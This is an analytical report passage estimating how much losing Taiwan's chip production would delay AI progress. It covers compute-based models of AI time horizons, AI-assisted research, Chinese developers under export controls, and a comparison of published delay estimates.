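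Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. More experimental compute raises this rate, and past improvements lower it. If E grows steadily, the two effects eventually balance, and A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. The model also assumes that training and experiments each take a fixed share of research and development (R&D) compute, so C and E grow at the same rate.

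The last step relies on history. Both time horizons and R&D compute grew at roughly constant exponential rates until 2025. In this model, that is only possible if F is a power law, meaning that doubling effective compute always multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. The result is

growth of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

where γ is the exponent of the power law and growth rates are logarithmic. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of time horizons.

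Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share nearly the same methods but differ in training compute, so any difference in their horizons should come from compute alone. Under the power law, the two families should form parallel straight lines on logarithmic axes. A single slope for both families explained most of the variation within them, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which gave the small ones far more text for their size. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949.

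This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from two families and 30 data points, and most of the time horizons are inferred from other benchmarks. It also tests only the first equation. The claim that better methods depend on experimental compute matters more after a disruption, but it is still an assumption.

The forecast starts from OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030. Compute is projected to grow at nearly its old pace until about 2028, then more slowly. AI models would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because time horizons at 80% reliability start out shorter, so more of the remaining growth has to happen after compute growth slows.

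If the flattening at the top of the lines is real, the delays get longer. In a version of the forecast that includes the flattening, a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the second equation has a smaller effect, with halved compute growth cutting the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

### When compute stops growing suddenly

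These forecasts all describe a gradual slowdown caused by limits on spending. Losing Taiwan's fabs would stop compute growth within months, and the proportional rule is misleading in that case. It predicts that progress would stop as soon as compute growth did, but researchers would keep finding improvements by running experiments on their existing chips. The rule applies only once the growth of A has had time to adjust to the growth of E.

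Whitfill and colleagues do not work out a sudden stop, but their second equation can be extended to cover it. Let a be the growth rate of A, and g_E the growth rate of experimental compute before the stop. The equation implies that

(da/dt)/a = λ·g_E − β·a

Before the stop, a is steady at g₀ = (λ/β)·g_E. Once E is constant, the first term disappears and da/dt = −βa². Solving this from the starting value g₀ gives

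a(t) = g₀/(1 + λ·g_E·t)

Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for the ratio λ/β at OpenAI but give no value for λ alone, so the 0.5 used here is an assumption. A g_E of 1.4 a year means that compute quadruples annually, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. With these values, algorithmic progress falls to half its old speed after 1/(0.5 × 1.4) = 1.43 years, or about 17 months.

Total progress would slow more abruptly, because training compute would stop growing at once. Before the stop, training compute adds 1.4 a year to the logarithm of effective compute and better methods add 1.33. Total progress would therefore drop immediately to about half its old speed, then keep slowing as a falls. The table converts this slowdown into months of progress at the old pace.

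| Time since compute stopped growing | Speed of algorithmic progress | Total progress, in months at the old pace | Delay so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 59% | 4 months | 8 months |
| 2 years | 42% | 7 months | 17 months |
| 3 years | 32% | 9 months | 27 months |
| 5 years | 22% | 13 months | 47 months |

If γ is 0.454, the value estimated from Llama and Qwen, time horizons would become 2.1 times as long over the first two years, compared with about 12 times as long on the old trend.

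The assumed value of λ has little effect on the delay. The delay after two years is 15 months at λ = 0.25 and 18 months at λ = 1. The speed of algorithmic progress before the stop is very uncertain, but it doesn't change the delay much either. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods become 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 37. If the true figure were tenfold, the delay after two years would be about 15 months.

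Some of the progress made during the stop would also slow later progress, because researchers would use up the easier ideas. In these equations, the efficiency of methods depends in the long run only on the amount of experimental compute. If compute stood still for one year and then resumed its old growth from where it had stopped, the delay would be 8 months at the end of that year, 10 months a year later, and eventually the full 12. The delay would be shorter if chip deliveries rose above their old level for a while.

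Human researchers could keep progress from stopping entirely. In the version that includes them, labour has a weight of about two-thirds in algorithmic research, and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. If hiring continued at that rate with a fixed stock of chips, total progress would eventually settle at about a seventh of its previous pace. But few companies would hire that fast in a recession, especially if new recruits had to share the same chips.

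The slowdown shown in the table might start later for the leading developers. They could shift chips from inference to research or outbid others for rented compute, which would keep their research compute growing for perhaps a year while the world's stock of chips stayed flat. They would also still release models that were already in training when the chips stopped coming.

### The faster trend since 2024

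If time horizons grow in proportion to compute, their growth should speed up only when compute growth does. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, time horizon growth increased by 40% in October 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

The acceleration also appears in other measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress accelerated on three of the measures: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress was two to three times as fast among reasoning models, which write out long chains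 of working before they answer. The fourth measure, which used unusual machine-learning tasks and allowed only five attempts, showed no acceleration.

Compute growth has not sped up nearly as much. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Its paper *Training compute of frontier AI models* finds that the compute of the largest AI models grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024. Epoch AI also reports that growth in the compute of newly sold chips worldwide has slowed, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since.

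OpenAI's compute grew a little faster in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it rose 3.7-fold in 2024, from about 103,000 H100e to 386,000, and 4.5-fold in 2025, to 1.74 million. But the share that went to R&D fell in 2025, so research compute grew more slowly than the total. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. A tenfold yearly rise in time horizons would therefore require a roughly tenfold yearly rise in compute, more than twice what OpenAI had.

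The model therefore fails to account for a large part of recent progress. A plausible explanation is that developers moved a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning, in which an AI model practises on problems with checkable answers. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, another LessWrong post, argues that this kind of training was rapidly catching up with pretraining, the older stage in which a model learns to predict text. The speed-up would end once it caught up, after moving the long-term trend forward by less than a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* also predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027 for this reason.

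If the explanation is right, total compute would again determine the rate of progress by the time of a disruption, and the delays in the table would be about right. If the faster pace came from something that needs little compute, such as AI tools that help researchers, more of the speedup would continue after the loss of new chips. We can't yet tell from the data which is the case. The acceleration is clearest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so it may overstate how much AI has improved at other work.

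### How far better methods depend on scale

The sudden-stop calculation assumes that a better method works equally well at any scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace this gain to particular inventions by replacing the newer components of a small modern AI model with older ones and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the components saved less than half of the compute, and all the tested changes together gave less than a tenfold gain.

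The largest single change was the switch from LSTMs, which process text one word at a time, to transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. The benefit grew greatly with scale. A transformer was about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM in the smallest experiments and 29 times as efficient in somewhat larger ones. If this trend held at larger scales, the advantage would have been about 77 times at 2017 compute levels and at least 350 times at 2023 levels.

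Another change of this kind was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger AI model and more training data. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The exact share is uncertain because they extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters to models with thousands of times more. They also left out data quality and everything invented after 2023. Still, the two changes made up more than half of the gains when the researchers raised or lowered the estimated effect of scale by 25%.

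Much apparent algorithmic progress may therefore come from old inventions becoming more useful at larger scales. If compute stopped growing, AI models would keep their existing benefits, but further gains from this source would stop immediately. Algorithmic progress would slow more sharply than the formula predicts. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that inventions that help only at very large scales are hard to discover without very large experiments. That problem would be less severe after a disruption, because laboratories could still run experiments as large as today's.

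Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme case in which better methods help only until they make full use of the available training compute. If compute stayed fixed, progress would then reach a ceiling. But they also give a good reason to doubt that the past is a guide to how researchers would respond to slower compute growth. Researchers have developed methods for larger scales because they expected to have more compute every year. If they expected the same compute for five years, they would look for methods that got more out of it, as university researchers already do.

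Some improvements, such as better training data, also depend less on scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, while the creators of a newer one claimed a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues say developers may be able to gain from filtering web text only once, but expect that they could keep creating new practice problems for reinforcement learning. Those problems help only if developers have enough compute to train models on them. The shift to reasoning was by one estimate worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but it also made AI models more expensive to run, a serious drawback when compute is scarce.

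### Could AI researchers make up for missing chips?

The strongest objection to Whitfill's model is that AI systems could do much of the research themselves. If they chose better experiments, a laboratory would learn more from the same chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their equations rule out this possibility and say their forecasts hold only until AI begins to speed up its own development.

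*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, treats AI speeding up its own development as a real possibility. In the model, AI first takes over all of a laboratory's coding. This makes experiments faster to set up, but the benefit shrinks because the laboratory still has limited compute to run them on. AI systems then improve at what the team calls research taste, which covers choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. If taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without extra compute.

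The simulations range from superintelligence within months of fully automated research to AI self-improvement that stalls until more compute arrives. One author's settings give a 26% chance that AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence in under a year. These simulations allow compute to keep growing, so the chance would presumably be lower after a disruption. However, the author notes that AI projects could shift to research that needs more thought and fewer chips, which the simulations leave out. His settings give late 2030 as the median date for fully automated coding, and he personally expects it in 2032. A disruption in 2026 or 2027 would come well before either date, although the forecast is from December 2025 and progress since then may have moved it earlier.

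Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the loop must be to sustain itself. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of methods adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. Researchers must then double their effort to keep methods improving at the same rate, because ideas have become harder to find. The loop sustains itself if the more capable AI supplies all of that extra effort, which means each ECI point must increase research effort by about 15%.

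The actual gain has been about 9% per point, based on Anthropic engineers' reports that AI made them four times as productive after the best Claude models had gained 16 points. At that rate, doubling efficiency adds less than 50% to research effort, when 100% is needed. Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and research depends on more than engineering. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

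Combining this with the sudden-stop formula gives a rough estimate of how much AI assistance could help after a disruption. At 9% per point, algorithmic progress would take about three years to fall to half speed, instead of 17 months. But the delay after two years would shrink only from 17 months to 15, because training compute would still not be growing. Even at the 15% threshold, total progress would continue at only half its old pace. AI would have to far exceed the threshold to make up for the missing chips within a few years.

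The loop may reach that point. Cunningham and colleagues think it is strengthening, and some evidence supports them. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. When the number of chips is fixed, however, a laboratory that runs more AI researchers has to run fewer experiments, because both use the same accelerators.

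Other evidence suggests that AI agents doing research soon run out of easy improvements. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain, and their returns fell much more slowly.

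AI might also speed up only some parts of the work. If two processes each use half of a training run's compute and AI makes one of them need almost none, the run needs about half as much compute as before, and the other process then limits further gains. A laboratory could therefore make rapid progress in the first year of a shortage and little after that. The main uncertainty is whether clever reasoning can replace experiments, which nobody has measured well. One attempt to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for compute was inconclusive.

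### Chinese developers under export controls

The nearest real case is China, where US export controls have limited developers' access to advanced chips since 2022. Chinese companies had about 6% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The Horinger site has roughly 100,000 H100e, about what OpenAI had in total at the end of 2023.

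Despite this, commonly quoted estimates put the best Chinese AI models only a few months to a year behind the best American ones. The estimated gap varies by test, and Chinese models tend to do better on public benchmarks than on unfamiliar tasks.

Whitfill's model would predict a somewhat longer lag. If the largest Chinese developer had a quarter of all Chinese compute, which is only a guess, it had about 290,000 H100e at the end of 2025. OpenAI had passed that level about 15 months earlier, so the Chinese developer should have been about 15 months behind if capability depended only on a developer's own compute.

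The gap is smaller partly because the controls never cut China off completely. Chinese companies kept adding compute from a low base, using weaker Nvidia chips made for their market and Huawei's stockpile of foreign parts. In Whitfill's model, a developer that starts with less compute but expands as fast as the leader stays a fixed distance behind, while one whose compute stops growing falls further behind its old trend every month. China's experience is therefore better evidence of what happens when developers have few chips than of what happens when they get no new ones.

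Chinese developers can also learn from the leaders by training their AI models on answers written by stronger ones (distillation) and by reading published research. Just knowing that a method worked for OpenAI saves them many failed experiments. If Taiwan's fabs were lost, the leading laboratories would have nobody ahead of them to copy, so they would slow down more than the Chinese record suggests.

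Efficient methods are more relevant to a disruption. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have worked hard to get more out of limited hardware, for example with the mixture-of-experts design of DeepSeek-R1. This supports the argument that researchers find different improvements when compute is scarce. But American developers have already adopted many of these methods, so they could not gain from them again.

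A disruption would probably narrow the gap between American and Chinese AI developers. American developers would lose most of the compute growth that kept them ahead, while Chinese developers could keep catching up by copying known methods and would still get some new chips from SMIC.

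## Published estimates of the delay and why they differ

Published estimates of the delay from losing Taiwan range from 20 months to 15 years, but they measure different things. Some give the time until AI reaches a certain level, some the time until chip production recovers, and one the time until other companies match TSMC's technology.

### The 2023 estimate and the argument over Samsung

The most detailed public estimate comes from a forecasting essay rather than a study of chips. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) list ten conditions for the arrival of "transformative AGI". They define this as AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They multiply the ten probabilities and get 0.4%. One condition is that no war derails progress, which they put at 70%.

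That 70% combines two guesses. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, most likely over Taiwan, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past 2042. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance of derailment, which leaves 70%. The 40% rests partly on a 2021 forecast by a group with strong records, who gave a 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years. At a constant risk, that becomes 36% over 15 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this a little high, but raised their overall figure because a country that saw a rival close to AGI would have a new reason to attack.

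The 75% implies a length of delay only if we assume when AGI would otherwise have arrived. If it was equally likely to arrive at any time in the last five years before the deadline, a three-year delay would push it past the deadline 60% of the time, and reaching 75% would take a delay of almost four years. If it was equally likely to arrive at any time in the last ten years, reaching 75% would take seven and a half. The figure also covers nuclear wars, which would do far more damage than the loss of chips.

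Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected AGI near the end of their period if it came at all, and they advise readers who expect it within five or ten years to lower the estimated risk of derailment substantially. They treat war as a delay rather than a permanent obstacle. In their estimate for 2100, the chance of avoiding derailment by war rises from 70% to 90%, because there would be time to rebuild.

Their argument doesn't depend on anyone destroying the fabs. They quote Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who said an invasion would leave the company's factories "not operable" because they need constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, parts and software. Even a quick, bloodless takeover followed by trade sanctions would therefore cut off most AI chips.

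A reader objected in 2023 that this overstated TSMC's importance, since Samsung was only about one generation behind, Intel was perhaps two behind, and Nvidia had recently been making graphics chips at Samsung. The reply was that AGI would still be feasible without TSMC, but would probably come "a handful of years" later. Nvidia would have to move its designs to Samsung, and then someone would have to build enough new fabs for all of TSMC's former customers. Companies might also delay building while they waited to see whether the conflict would spread.

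The objection is right about technology but barely addresses volume. Based on rough figures for older nodes, a chip made one generation back does about a third less arithmetic. When compute grows 2.5-fold a year, growth makes up that loss in about five months. Losing 90% of the chips is a much bigger problem, and a competitor with nearly equal technology but a twelfth of TSMC's foundry revenue can't solve it.

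The reply also argued that Nvidia might not be able to switch to Samsung at all. In 2023, Nvidia would probably have lost a bidding war for Samsung's capacity to Apple, which was making about $10 billion in profit a month. By 2035, Nvidia might be the world's biggest chip designer and already fill the fabs of both TSMC and Samsung, so Samsung would have no spare capacity.

The first reason had stopped applying by 2026, when AI was taking wafers away from phones. The second had come partly true nine years early, since Samsung's order book appeared to be full, including orders for Nvidia and AMD parts. But Samsung was also making phone and car chips, and in an emergency AI companies could outbid some of those customers, so Samsung could take on a small part of their production. The time it takes to redesign a chip is a stronger objection than the full order book.

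### From 20 months to 15 years

The longest estimate comes from Jordan Schneider, who writes the newsletter ChinaTalk. In 2022 he predicted that if war or an embargo destroyed Taiwan's chip industry, world production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years, and that replacing the industry would cost trillions of dollars. His estimate is so much worse than the others because he claimed that Samsung and Intel could not make chips without Taiwanese inputs. If that were true, the share of former deliveries that continues (f) would be close to zero for years.

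The evidence for that claim is weak (see the chapter on production outside Taiwan). Schneider's prediction also came before TSMC's first Arizona fab opened. If Samsung, Intel and the Arizona fab all kept making chips at 4 nm or below, chipmaking would still be well ahead of where it was in the early 2000s, so fifteen years is probably far too long.

Eric Breckenfeld, then director of technology policy at the Semiconductor Industry Association, gave a better argument for a long delay when Schneider interviewed him. He said it would be optimistic to expect new fabs in the United States, Japan and South Korea within a few years, and warned that they might have poor yields. In the worst case, where TSMC's engineers were also unavailable, he thought the rest of the world would be "a decade behind, at least". That is close to the slow end of the recovery range for a permanent loss, which is nine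 years under much the same assumption about engineers.

His estimate therefore depends on how many experienced people could leave. In the same interview, Hassan Khan, an engineering and policy researcher, expected some of the suppliers' staff to leave and take their knowledge to fabs in other countries, but with a delay. Yadav and Reason point out that evacuating all of TSMC's roughly 73,000 employees would be impractical. Moving a small group with rare skills would be easier, but somebody would have to identify them in time, and a fast invasion could trap them. Yadav and Reason therefore consider an evacuation unlikely. If they are right, the middle recovery estimate of six years is more likely to be too short than too long.

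At the other extreme, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a LessWrong post from late 2025 or early 2026, cites an estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The post gives no method and identifies the source only as "this report". Taken literally, the estimate is about technology, and a competitor that learned to make an equally good chip in 20 months might still lack the fabs to make many of them. An emergency redesign for another foundry would take a year and a half to two years, so 20 months is believable as the time to the first substantial deliveries, but it is much too short as the time to replace TSMC's output.

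The Taiwanese researcher who predicted three years without new iPhones was considering an even narrower disruption. According to Tom's Hardware, he works for the bureau that runs the Hsinchu Science Park and was imagining a missile strike on the park, which houses six major TSMC fabs and more than 600 technology companies and research bodies. TSMC makes 5 nm and 3 nm chips in other parts of Taiwan, so losing Hsinchu alone would remove less output than the permanent-loss case. It could still slow recovery, since TSMC develops its new processes there. The iPhone estimate also doesn't apply well to AI, because Apple can't sell this year's phone without this year's chip, whereas a laboratory can keep working on last year's accelerators.

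### Simulations, games and a market

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, another LessWrong post (2025), tries to simulate the effect on AI directly. It starts from the scenario *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain, a fictional American company, increases its compute about 3.4-fold a year and reaches very advanced AI in late 2027. The post assumes that American and Chinese fabs together make about 10% or less of the chips formerly sold worldwide, so an invasion would cut deliveries to American AI companies by a factor of 12 to 18. It gives no source for the 10%, but this equals the highest value of f in the first six months.

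The post mainly examines whether China would overtake the United States and doesn't state a delay for OpenBrain alone, but its code implies one. In the version where progress depends on the total operations a company has carried out, an invasion in November 2026 delays OpenBrain by about six months, from late 2027 to spring 2028. If the government gave OpenBrain its American rivals' chips, which the post counts as 2.5 times as much compute, the company would reach the same total about four months early.

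Two assumptions explain most of why the six-month estimate is so short. The first is that existing chips keep adding operations at full speed after the invasion, so a company already close to its target reaches it without new ones. In the capability model, by contrast, a company that repeats last year's amount of computing makes much less progress than it did when its compute was growing. The second is that chip deliveries start growing 3.4-fold a year again as soon as they have fallen. After an 18-fold cut, they would return to their old level in less than two and a half years, much faster than anyone could replace Taiwan's fabs. The code also never cuts the Chinese company's supply, although according to the post both countries would lose Taiwanese chips, so the post's conclusions about who would win deserve little weight.

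*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a strategy game in which players run governments and AI companies that race to build transformative AI. In about a third of the most recent sessions, compute was the leading reason for Chinese action against Taiwan, and China used force to take TSMC's factories. This set American companies back significantly, but disruptions to the chip supply usually slowed AI instead of stopping it.

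These results are better evidence of how players behave than of how much losing chips would slow AI progress. Progress slows in the games because, when a team blockades Taiwan, the facilitators lower the research capacity of the teams that lose chips. Each turn also represents about two years, which is too coarse to distinguish a delay of six months from one of eighteen. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that their games may have understated the loss, because the games assumed that Arizona would be producing chips by 2026 or 2027, whereas in 2024 the researchers expected 2028. TSMC's first fab there opened in late 2024, so the games were too pessimistic in this respect.

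Some people think a war could bring advanced AI sooner by boosting military research, but two low estimates suggest that most people who have thought about the question expect the loss of chips to matter more. Traders on the play-money prediction market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* put the chance that the research boost would outweigh the damage to chip supply at 18%. The guess in the 2023 discussion of the AGI essay was maybe a 20% chance that an invasion would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely. The market's price is weak evidence because the market is small and will pay out only if a war happens.

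Few forecasts specifically address a war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says that the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, doesn't mention a conflict in its overall forecasts, and that most other forecasters assume any conflict would be about AI. It asks for new estimates because the earlier discussions it found were more than two years old. It cites figures for the delay but offers no estimate of its own.

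### Where the gaps come from

| Estimate | Figure | What it measures | Assumption that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider, 2022 | About 15 years | World chip production | Fabs outside Taiwan fail too |
| Breckenfeld, 2022 | 10 years or more | Chipmaking ability elsewhere | TSMC's engineers are unavailable |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | "A handful of years" | AI that does nearly all work cheaply | AGI is still many years away |
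| Taiwanese researcher | 3 years | New iPhones | Only Hsinchu is hit, and old chips are no substitute |
| Unnamed report cited on LessWrong | 20 months | Competitors' technology | Matching TSMC's quality is enough |
| *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, 2025 | About 6 months, from its code | Total operations by one company | Advanced AI is a year away, and supply regrows quickly |

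The largest disagreements are about how long recovery would take and what has to recover. Estimates of 20 months and ten years could both be right if copying the technology took 20 months and replacing the lost production volume took ten years. The assumed loss of output explains little of the spread, because almost everyone starts from around 90% and only Schneider assumes much more.

The date of an estimate matters too, because chipmaking is slowly spreading to more places. Tom's Hardware reports a forecast that the United States will account for 28% of leading-edge manufacturing by 2032. If American companies could also package those chips, a disruption that year would leave f at 0.28 or more from the start, and the installed stock of chips would keep growing. Estimates from 2022 and 2023 apply to conditions in which almost no such fallback existed.

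Some claims that sound like delay estimates are about which country would lead. TrendForce reports experts' warnings that the United States might eventually lose the AI race to China if it had to rely on Intel alone. That could happen whether the delay was short or long. The warnings also leave out TSMC's Arizona plants, which would probably supply more accelerators than Intel in the first two years.

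### The delay in each reference case

The earlier formulas for the stock of chips and for AI capability can be combined into one estimate. Let S₀ be the stock when the disruption begins, S the stock t years later, and P the progress made since then, measured in years at the old pace. With the values used so far (stock growth of 0.92 a year, λ = 0.5 and λ/β = 0.95), the two formulas give

P = [ln(S/S₀) + 1.9 ln(1 + 0.46J)] / 1.79

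where J is the sum over time, from the start of the disruption, of √(S/S₀). The first term is the gain from more training compute, and the second is the gain from better methods. Dividing by 1.79 converts the total into years of normal progress. The delay so far is t − P.

In the middle version of a permanent loss, the stock is 5% larger after two years and J is 2.0. The first term is then 0.04 and the second 1.24, so P is 0.71 years. AI would make almost nine months of progress in two years, leaving it about 15 months behind. The earlier calculation for a complete stop gave 17 months because it was based on OpenAI, which had more growth to lose. The new calculation assumes that AI developers' compute grows and shrinks with the world's stock.

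The length of the delay depends on the milestone, so the table gives delays for two levels of capability, those that AI would otherwise have reached one year and three years after the disruption began. The low estimates combine the fast recovery times with the high values of f, and the high estimates combine the slow recovery times with the low values. In the permanent-loss case, deliveries rise steadily from their two-year level to their old level, while in the other two cases they return to the old level in one step. In all three cases, they then grow 2.5-fold a year again.

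| Case | Milestone | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption of one month | Due after 1 year | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| | Due after 3 years | 1 month | 4 months | 7 months |
| Cut-off of one year | Due after 1 year | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| | Due after 3 years | 11 months | 15 months | 21 months |
| Permanent loss | Due after 1 year | 16 months | 22 months | 31 months |
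| | Due after 3 years | 3.2 years | 4.9 years | 7.2 years |

For later milestones, the delay approaches the recovery time. If deliveries return to their old level after six years and then grow as they did before, compute growth ends up six years behind its original path, and in this model AI progress eventually does too.

As the table shows, the delay depends on how far away the milestone was, which explains much of the disagreement between published estimates. The same permanent loss would delay a milestone one year away by less than two years, and a milestone three years away by about five. Someone who expects AGI almost immediately should therefore expect a much shorter delay than someone who expects it in the 2030s, even if they agree on everything about chips. The 2023 estimate of a "handful of years" fits the middle estimate for a permanent loss well. Treating the twenty-month figure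 as the time until deliveries recovered gives a delay of about 14 months for a milestone one year away.

Recovery time affects the delay more than any other input for both a cut-off and a permanent loss. In the middle version of a permanent loss, increasing only the recovery time from four years to nine raises the delay to the three-year milestone from 3.4 years to 6.9. Changing only f during the first two years, from its high value to its low one, raises that delay from 4.7 years to 5.0. For a cut-off, varying the recovery time moves the delay to the one-year milestone from 9 months to about 16, while varying f changes it by less than two months.

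Surviving production has little effect on the delay because even the high value of f leaves deliveries far below the level needed for normal growth. Extra chips in the first two years would help the companies that got them a lot, but returning to large-scale production sooner shortens the delay most. In practice, surviving production can also speed that return, because companies can train engineers at a working fab or packaging line outside Taiwan and expand it.

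The delay from an interruption depends most on what happens after the fabs restart. A month's stop in Taiwan need not delay the construction of new fabs, so deliveries might return immediately to the level they would have reached without the stop. In the middle version, this would cut the delay to the one-year milestone from three months to about six weeks, and the delay to the three-year milestone to about two weeks. An immediate return seems the more plausible outcome, provided that the stop damaged few machines. It is much less likely after a year-long cut-off, because machines for Taiwan's new fabs could not have arrived.

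Moving chips between users could change the results for a leading developer far more than for AI as a whole. Suppose one company doubled its research compute on the first day of a permanent loss, by closing its products or taking over a rival's chips, and kept that larger share. In the middle version, its delay to the one-year milestone would fall from 22 months to about three, and its delay to the three-year milestone from 4.9 years to about 3.5. The three-month figure is probably too optimistic, since moving that many chips to new work would take months. Still, the example shows how a war could coincide with faster progress at one laboratory for a while, which would have to happen for the minority view in the prediction market to be right.

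The three-year figures also assume that, without a disruption, compute would have kept growing 2.5-fold a year. Spending limits might have slowed that growth anyway. In that case, a disruption would take away less growth, and developers could catch up faster once chips were available again, so the delay would be shorter than the table shows. If AI systems began to do much of the research themselves, it would no longer make sense to measure the delay against the old pace of progress.
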